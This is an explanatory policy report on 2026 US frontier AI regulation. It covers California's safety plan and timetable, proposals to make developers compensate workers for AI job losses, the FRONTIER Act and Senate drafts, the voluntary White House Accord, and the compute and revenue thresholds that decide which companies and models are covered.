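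Some critics think the plan's safety standards would achieve too little. In a comment on Moses's article, the LessWrong contributor Raemon argued that the next few models will not be unsafe, and that the real need is to slow down training. On that view, safety standards would be more of a "speedbump" than a real delay. If Raemon is right, the cap is the most important part of the plan, although it also has the weakest political support.

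### The timetable for legislation

On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before his term ends. The legislature returns on December 7, which would leave it a little over two weeks. Newsom has also asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

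Becerra takes office in January and has promised to move quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin noticed that the list omits the cap on AI-driven research. Becerra called the report "a starting point" and left room to go further where the evidence supports it, so the cap may return.

A bill that California passes in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028, and Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement could become possible as early as the summer of 2027. An urgency bill takes effect when the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each, but such a bill could still fail if some of them objected to its strongest provisions. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three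 months after the session ends. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, has urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers.

Even with a law passed that way, verifiers might not be available right away, because Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, just to publish the criteria and procedures for organizations that want to apply.

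## The case for making AI developers pay for job losses

California's November 2026 plan covers catastrophic risk but not job losses. Other proposals are based on the idea that a company whose AI puts people out of work should pay for the cost it imposes on them. The fullest legal version is the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a ballot measure by Alexander Oldham, a Californian, that would create a state commission with power to make developers compensate workers.

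The measure never reached the ballot. Oldham filed it in December 2025, amended it in January, and got permission to collect signatures on February 4, 2026. It needed 546,651 signatures by August 3, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). Oldham withdrew it about three weeks after the February approval. The state's notice to county officials, *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (Hackeling, 2026), does not include a reason.

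### Job loss as a cost to others

The argument depends on externalities, which are costs that fall on someone other than whoever causes them. A factory that dumps waste in a river can sell its goods more cheaply because people downstream pay for the damage. Oldham applied this reasoning to AI. When employers replace staff with an AI model, the workers lose income and taxpayers fund the services they then need, while the developer collects the revenue. Having to pay for these losses would give the developer a reason to prevent them, perhaps by designing products that help workers instead of replacing them.

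Economists usually treat losses caused by competition differently from losses caused by pollution. When a better product replaces an old one, customers gain, and the law doesn't make the winner compensate the loser, just as carmakers never had to pay carriage makers. An employer that replaces staff with AI also benefits, as do its customers if prices fall, so it isn't obvious why the developer alone should pay.

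Supporters have a stronger argument on fairness than on efficiency. A country can become richer while the people who lost their jobs become much poorer through no fault of their own. AI may also affect so many occupations at once that these workers have fewer other jobs to move into than the carriage makers did. This is a strong reason to help them, but general taxation could fund that help. To show that particular developers should pay, supporters need to connect each company's product to the losses.

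### How the ballot measure would have worked

The measure would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. Each covered company, broadly a large developer with substantial AI research in California, would have had to publish a protection plan, leaving out trade secrets. The plan had to show how the company would prevent, reduce or compensate for harm in five categories: workforce displacement, safety, loss of human control, threats to democracy and concentration of power. The company would have had to update the plan every year and before any major expansion of its AI's capabilities or use.

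The commission would have certified companies that matched the best practices already in use at one or more developers. A certified company could have expanded its AI after giving 14 days' notice. Other companies would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could have delayed them for up to 180 days if a certified competitor had shown that better protections were feasible. It could not have delayed the whole industry. This rule would have served workers badly, because if no developer did much for people who lost their jobs, the commission could not have delayed any of them for doing too little.

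The commission could also have ordered a company to reduce or compensate for job losses. It first had to find, on substantial evidence, that:

1. identifiable job losses in California had happened or were reasonably certain to happen;
2. they resulted from the adoption of the company's AI systems, or of systems with substantially similar capabilities;
3. the company's contribution was not remote or speculative;
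4. the order did not exceed the company's share of the losses.

For the third and fourth findings, the commission would still have had to estimate how much the company contributed, even though the second finding seems not to require tracing each lost job to one company's model.

Market share is one possible basis for such an estimate. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she couldn't identify which company had made the doses her mother took. Each company's liability depended on its share of the market. But the court knew which drug was at issue, whereas it is often unclear whether AI caused a job loss at all.

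Two other limits resemble rules that the US Supreme Court has applied to building permits. A city that attaches a condition to a permit must show that the condition has an "essential nexus" with the harm the building would do and is roughly proportional to that harm. The city can charge a builder for roads to handle the traffic from a new shopping center, but not for an unrelated museum. Under Oldham's version, the commission could make a company address job losses that its AI caused, but could not use those losses as a pretext for funding something else. The commission had to justify each order in writing, and a court could decide whether the order was proportionate without deferring to the commission.

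The commission could also have charged for predicted losses if it had substantial evidence of how employers were likely to use the AI. It would later have adjusted the charge to match the actual losses. If the predicted losses did not occur within three years, the company would have received a refund or credit.

The refund would have protected companies from bad forecasts, but it would have worked poorly when the payments prevented job losses. For example, if a developer paid employers to keep staff they would otherwise have replaced with AI, and this prevented layoffs, the developer could have asked for its money back. The measure made no exception for losses that the company's own payments had prevented.

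Companies could have chosen to meet their obligations by restricting what their AI did, providing services such as retraining, paying workers directly or contributing to a fund. They could also have provided AI services instead of money, if these offset the harm equally well. For example, a developer might have offered a laid-off accountant free AI tutoring, which would have cost the company very little. The tutoring might have helped the accountant find work eventually, but it wouldn't have replaced the lost wages in the meantime. The commission would therefore have needed to be strict about what counted as equivalent.

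### What a large developer would have paid

A developer with $6 billion in yearly California revenue would have owed an annual assessment of up to 0.5 percent of that revenue, capped at $20 million. Without the cap, the full rate would have come to $30 million. At that rate, the cap would have applied to any company with more than $4 billion in California revenue, so the largest developers would have paid the lowest rates.

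If the same developer had materially violated its protection plan for three months, the penalty could have reached 15 percent of its California revenue for that period. On revenue of $1.5 billion, the maximum would have been $225 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Assessments and penalties would have gone into a fund for administering the measure, not to workers. In *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on budgets, estimated that the state would need tens of millions of dollars a year to run the commission, so one $225 million penalty could have covered at least two years. The office also noted that companies might change their research or investment in the state in response to the measure.

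Workers would have had to rely on the commission's orders, and the measure set no rate for them. Suppose the commission had predicted that AI would cost 10,000 Californians their jobs, that this developer's systems would account for 30 percent of the losses, and that helping each worker would cost $20,000. The developer would have owed $60 million. If only 6,000 people had lost their jobs after three years, its share would have fallen to $36 million, and it could have recovered $24 million. But if the developer had persuaded a court at the start that its systems accounted for only 10 percent of the losses, it would have owed $20 million. Because so much money would have depended on this uncertain percentage, companies would have had good reason to spend heavily on disputing it.

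### The worker protections California passed in 2026

On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work. They apply to employers in every industry, and none requires an AI developer to pay for job losses.

SB 947 concerns decisions by automated systems, such as software that scores workers' performance. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If the employer relies mainly on the system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker in writing. The worker can then ask for a description of the personal data used in the decision.

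The review could be fairly shallow because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the score, so bad data could distort both the score and the review. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though the state can also seek punitive damages. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on the subject, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

SB 951 adds to a law that requires employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this law did not require employers to say when AI was the reason. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer that must give notice of layoffs caused substantially by automation will also have to state how many jobs are affected, what tasks the technology will take over and what type of system it is. The state will publish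 summaries every quarter.

The notice duty still covers only closures, long-distance relocations, and layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at sites with at least 75 employees. A company that replaces 40 people with AI does not have to report it.

Legislators had considered a much stronger bill. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that an early version would have required 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Larger employers would also have had to let affected workers bid first for other jobs in the company. Employers would have had to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for a position. The final law replaces that last requirement with a state report on AI and hiring, due by January 1, 2028.

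The two surveillance laws are also narrow. The text of AB 1331 mainly bans employers from monitoring workers in workplace bathrooms, though a summary of a broader draft also mentions break rooms and locker rooms (GovBuddy's *AB 1331*, 2026). AB 1883 bans AI tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems (GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026). Both set penalties of up to $500 per violation.

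Unions welcomed all four laws as a start. In the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said the laws showed how to "begin to put guardrails on AI at work". Some employers thought the laws went too far. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) objected that SB 947 regulated low-risk uses of automated systems and created compliance burdens and legal risk. The laws may give workers better information and fairer treatment, but they do little for people who have lost their jobs.

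### The evidence on what is causing job losses

A commission like Oldham's would need to know how many Californians had lost work to AI and which companies' AI was responsible. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI may be reducing demand for some workers, but that evidence is far too weak to show what share of the losses each company caused.

In November 2026, two organizations that study work, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that AI may be suppressing hiring, but cautioned that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom could also be responsible (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). AI companies help fund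 RAISE US, although the finding about AI reflects poorly on them.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. Levanon earlier estimated a gap of about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by extending the trend from 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew steadily. The longer period includes a severe recession, so it probably gives a slower trend and a smaller gap. Neither calculation can establish how many people employers would have hired without AI.

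An even bigger problem is that the ballot measure might have missed AI's main effect on employment. According to the November report, most of the missing workers had never been hired, rather than losing jobs they already had. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent smaller than usual. Oldham's measure was written for workers "displaced by AI", which may not include a graduate who never got a first job. Even if it did, the commission would have had trouble identifying which graduates would otherwise have found work.

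Employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald. Without medical secretaries and assistants, an occupation that benefited from growth in healthcare, the decline was 1.6 percent. The figures don't show how much of the decline AI caused.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect on employment. But real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, and the effect was strongest among low-paid workers. If these findings are right, AI is mainly holding down the pay of people who keep their jobs, and a measure aimed at job losses would do little for them.

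Edlich and Slok measured exposure to AI with records of how people used Anthropic's Claude. A commission could demand similar records from every developer and use them to estimate each company's share of the job losses. But records of who uses a model don't identify the workers it replaces. An accountant who uses Claude all day may keep their job while a colleague loses theirs.

Most of this evidence fits the view of SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, which sees no sign of a general "jobs apocalypse" but some evidence that AI is weakening demand for young white-collar workers. Employers can also have several reasons for cutting the same jobs. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributes the decline in office jobs to a combination of earlier over-hiring, streamlining and automation. If a company would have made some cuts anyway and AI let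 it make them sooner, there may be no clear answer to how many jobs were lost because of AI.

Forecasts of job losses are even less certain. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from a research program at Tufts University, estimates that AI makes 9.3 million American jobs vulnerable, with a plausible range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. A commission that charged developers based on such a forecast would probably have to issue large refunds or demand much more money later.

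California is starting to collect better data. The notices under SB 951 should show where employers blame automation for large layoffs, although some employers may blame AI for cuts that had more to do with poor management. Employers also have to identify only the type of AI system, not the company that made it, so the notices won't establish each developer's share. The California Senate's *AB 2545* (2026) describes a bill that proposed an expert panel to look for further gaps in the state's data on AI and work.

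### Paying without proof of causation

A tax on developers would avoid much of this difficulty, because the state would not have to show whose AI caused which loss. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor in 2026, proposed a token tax, which would charge AI companies for the tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that their models read and produce. Companies already count tokens, so the tax would be fairly easy to calculate. But a simple version would tax AI that helps workers at the same rate as AI that replaces them.

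Newsom has also considered directing some of the industry's revenue to public purposes. Executive Order N-6-26, from May 2026, gave the Government Operations Agency until October 15 to recommend ways to change AI companies' incentives. The law firm Reed Smith notes that these could include "voluntary or mandatory" programs to spend part of the companies' revenue on beneficial uses of AI, and that a mandatory program could mean a state levy. Such a levy might not help people who had lost their jobs. The order addressed job losses more directly by telling state agencies to review the layoff notice law and build a dashboard on AI's effects on employment.

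Some developers already fund help for workers voluntarily. In June 2026, former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched RAISE US, which works with states, employers and training organizations to help workers adapt (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026). Kelly Services reports that by its launch, RAISE US had secured more than half of its $1 billion goal from backers including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation.

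This is a lot of money for a charity but very little for the task. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud et al., 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade, even if the economy creates more jobs than it loses. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. The full $1 billion would provide about $90 per worker.

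Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would use public revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in fields such as caregiving and education. Irwin and Brown report that Sperling prefers this to relying on cash payments, because a tight job market gives workers more choice and more power to demand better pay. Creating jobs would also help graduates who never got a first job, since nobody would have to prove that AI had displaced them.

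### Whether job losses belong in a frontier AI law

One argument for separate laws is that employers, not developers, decide whom to dismiss. An employer knows which jobs it is cutting and why, while a developer may know only that a customer is using more of its service. Employers can also replace workers with smaller or specialized systems that a frontier AI law does not cover. Oldham's measure exempted models whose weights anyone could freely download and modify, so the commission would have had nobody to charge if an employer had switched to one of those.

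Combining the two subjects could also weaken safety regulation. The commission would have needed experts on biological weapons as well as experts on wages, and a long court fight over compensation could have taken up much of its time. Oldham seems to have anticipated some of this, since the measure's list of core provisions that should survive if a court struck down others included the safety category but not workforce displacement.

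Supporters of a combined law can reply that separate laws have so far achieved little. Legislators cut back SB 951 until it was mostly a reporting requirement, and none of the laws signed in September creates a fund for people who lose their jobs. Employers' notices also come late. A bookkeeper may get 60 days' warning of a layoff, or none, even if the developer knew months before release that its new model could do most of a bookkeeper's work.

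That reply is a good argument for requiring developers to give early warning, but a weaker one for making each of them pay for particular job losses. A state could require the transparency reports that developers already publish with new models to list the occupations most likely to be affected. It could then fund retraining and income support through general taxes or a levy on the whole industry, without having to decide whose model replaced the bookkeeper.

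## The case for one national rule or voluntary commitments

Some opponents of state frontier laws want more regulation than the states have passed, and want Congress to write one binding national law. Others want companies to regulate themselves, because they fear binding rules would slow American developers and let China overtake them. People easily confuse the two positions, partly because the Trump administration has argued for both. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, recounts that in March 2026 the administration urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. Three months later, the administration's order on testing frontier models ruled out mandatory licensing.

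### Fifty sets of rules

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells much the same product in every state, so a state that regulates training affects people who never voted for its legislators. If state rules differ, the developer has to meet the strictest one on each point. Unlike a state regulator, a federal agency could also draw on classified knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons, and its orders would apply nationwide.

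When President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said investment would be impossible if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, said state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills.

This is a poor description of the frontier laws. None of them requires a company to get approval for a model, and Sacks was counting bills on every AI subject, including those that would never pass. Only three states have full frontier laws, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats them as a single emerging framework. A developer can meet most of their requirements with one safety framework and one transparency report for each model. After a serious incident, it would have to notify agencies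 in all three states, but a report filed within the 72 hours allowed by New York and Illinois would normally meet California's 15-day deadline too.

The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast than as a description of current law. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, Illinois alone requires audits, and California may soon license its own verifiers. If ten states each licensed verifiers and demanded separate tests, a developer could pay ten times for much the same check. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds broad agreement among governments but continuing differences over definitions and scope. It also sees a benefit in the variety, since states can try different approaches. Congress could, for example, see whether Illinois's audits are useful before deciding whether to require them nationally.

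Compliance costs are a bigger worry for smaller companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, raises the same concern as Darren Kimura about a regulatory "moat", but gives no figures. The reasoning is sound in principle because many of these costs are fixed. If audits, filings and legal advice cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. But the $500 million threshold in the state laws spares smaller developers most of these costs.

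### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which borrowed heavily from the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a framework and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following it. These duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would also have required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

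The two sponsors split up their 269-page draft because, as a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors put the rules for frontier developers in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January.

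The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also need a framework and a yearly audit. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization.

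Because of the spending test, the national law could burden a startup more than the state laws do. A company that earned $20 million a year but had spent $1 billion on AI over three years would be exempt from the states' main duties but would still need a federal audit, which it could probably afford.

| | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | California's in force; New York's and Illinois's take effect January 1, 2027 | Discussion draft, since split up | Introduced, not passed |
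| Framework | Company sets its own standards | Closely follows the state laws | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
| Report on each new model | Required | Required | Required, but publication can wait if the release is confidential for security reasons |
| Reporting window | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours for imminent risk | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
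| Outside checks | Yearly audit in Illinois only, from 2028 | Licensed verifier every six months | Yearly audit; for very large developers, also a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |
| Whistleblower protections | California and Illinois | Ban on retaliation | None |
| Filing on ownership and contacts | New York and Illinois | None | Required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

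Under the FRONTIER Act, penalties can reach $1 million a day, so a developer that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the same formula in the June draft may be milder than the state laws, because those laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. But the federal formula is probably harsher for a single long violation.

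### What the FRONTIER Act would add to the state laws

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies could no longer set the whole standard themselves. The official would also have to review developers' confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which California's law doesn't require its Office of Emergency Services to do.

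The strength of the federal requirements would then depend on one under secretary. An under secretary who distrusted regulation could issue requirements that did little more than repeat the statute, and the bill would bar states from adding their own rules on disclosure, audits or incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* supports a strong national law but says it should displace state laws only if it meets certain minimum conditions. The group also insists that the government keep the authority to act when private auditors fail.

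For very large developers, the verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which is harder than judging whether it had followed its own framework. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass. For example, a model likely to speed up cancer research could pass at a level of risk where a model useful only for writing advertisements would fail.

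The verifier would send each report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say what it planned to do about any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. But the bill doesn't expressly require the company to follow the recommendations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that championed this kind of verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

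The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use once the danger is imminent. A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days from the application to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making new findings. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

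The FRONTIER Act would give developers less protection from a mistaken order than California's November plan, which would let them ask a court for a temporary injunction. Under the act, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never decide whether it had been justified. But the act would also protect companies from improvised bans by making this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

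### Trahan's rewrite and the Senate draft

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the relevant version of the FRONTIER Act may be different next year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

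That last change would divide supporters of a national law. It would satisfy those who want a minimum level of protection for every American, but not companies that want one set of rules, because California could still require more.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a more ambitious bill, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

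Unlike a list of required tests, a duty of care doesn't require legislators to predict which tests will matter in three years. But developers might not learn what the duty required until an agency issued guidance or a court ruled against one of them. The power to block a model would go further than any of the three state laws, and might go further than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the government stop a model only when the risk is imminent.

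OpenAI's June blueprint would make outside evaluation mandatory, but an evaluation could not block a release (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). That position is compatible with yearly audits but hard to reconcile with the Senate draft. It also limits what audits could achieve, since a company could release a model despite a damning evaluation.

Disclosure and audits are the most likely areas of agreement. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both already had support from large developers and safety advocates. But in early December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what the core of a law should be, or on whether it should override state laws.

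### Self-policing and competition with China

Companies can act much faster than legislatures. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and those under the FRONTIER Act would start at least a year after enactment. But six companies that signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September 2026 have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard when it stops working.

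Supporters of self-policing also argue that careless companies already face punishment. Sacks has made this point about existing security laws, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company careful in advance, but it is a weak deterrent against a disaster such as a pandemic, where the damage could far exceed what the company could pay.

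Trump's main concern is China. At the signing in December 2025, he predicted that the AI race would have only one winner, either the United States or China. If American companies had to wait for approval while Chinese companies released models, the American companies could lose customers and the United States could lose a military advantage.

The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule delays releases. The state laws cause very little delay, since a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. Trump's testing program could cause more. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the June order asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while technology companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet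 Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the final order "gets the balance right".

The China argument is more persuasive against a power to block releases or a cap on AI-driven research, because either could hold back an American company while its Chinese rivals continued. Even then, regulation might have some commercial benefit. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that many Americans distrust AI and that only quick action by Congress can restore their trust and let the technology flourish. In a September poll cited by the Associated Press, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

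Voluntary programs are not necessarily easier on small companies. The White House finished the framework for its testing program by its August deadline but would not disclose the contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Smaller labs complained about the secrecy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). A company can't prepare for a test without knowing what it covers, and a large lab with regular access to the White House is more likely to find out.

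### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document, on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A state law, by contrast, applies to any developer that meets its definition, whether or not the company agrees.

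The accord calls for four layers of control at each company:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

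The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before any auditing had taken place.

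A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it names no agency to supervise compliance. A breach would also be hard to prove, because the phrase "we believe each company should" states a belief rather than a promise. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticizes that phrase in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies commit more firmly only to regular meetings on standards.

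The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still be able to act, as Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't* argued about the voluntary pledges the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. The FTC can sue companies that mislead consumers, and it has brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow a privacy agreement between the United States and the European Union. The December deadlines are specific enough to make a similar case possible. If a company told customers it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the FTC would have a fairly clear false statement to challenge. It would have a harder case against a company that openly admitted missing the deadline.

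Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also a vice chair of the task force. He has opened an investigation into several AI companies but has warned against letting them use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord could eventually help companies do that, because it anticipates that its measures may become law. AI Central suspects the signatories are writing rules they already satisfy. If so, Congress could adopt the idea of outside audits without the accord's terms. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomes the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders, as the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers partly would.

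## Which companies and models the rules should cover

Unlike a voluntary accord, which binds whoever signs it, a law needs a test for whom it covers. The three state laws all use the number of computing operations used to train a model and the developer's revenue, so the text of SB 53 in AGORA is a fair guide to all of them.

The computing test is meant to identify models that might be dangerous. A developer can estimate how much computing a model will use before training it, when the model can't yet be tested, and so know in advance whether the law will apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computing only as a first filter, then using evaluations to determine what safeguards a model needs. The revenue test is meant to identify companies that can afford to comply. SB 53's findings state that the law aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but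 they also accept that such companies may one day build dangerous models and that California may then need another law.

### How the two tests count

The count of operations includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and any other material changes the developer makes. If the original run took 9 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The law counts each model separately, so two models of 8 × 10^25 operations each are both under the threshold.

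A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition requires the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, enough computing to exceed the threshold. How to count the computing used to make training data is less clear. The research group Epoch AI points out that developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and that regulations often leave these out. SB 53 mentions neither. A developer could run a huge model for months to generate training data for a small one, and the small model's training might still count as a small run.

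The revenue test counts a developer's gross revenue from every source, not only AI, and adds the revenue of its affiliates. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A lab that earns $50 million a year is a large frontier developer if a retailer with $40 billion in sales owns it. A minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor controls the developer. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a startup that had no revenue in 2026 and released a popular model in January 2027 would not have a large developer's duties until 2028.

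### Whether 10^26 still picks out the strongest models

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Many were well below that threshold, according to a post by another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In early 2025, however, the company had told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger.

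This is partly because training has become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after, so a fixed threshold exempts stronger models every year. President Biden's 2023 executive order already used 10^26 operations as the threshold for some of its duties. If the sixfold rate has held since then, 10^26 operations now achieve what would have taken about 2 × 10^28 when Biden signed the order.

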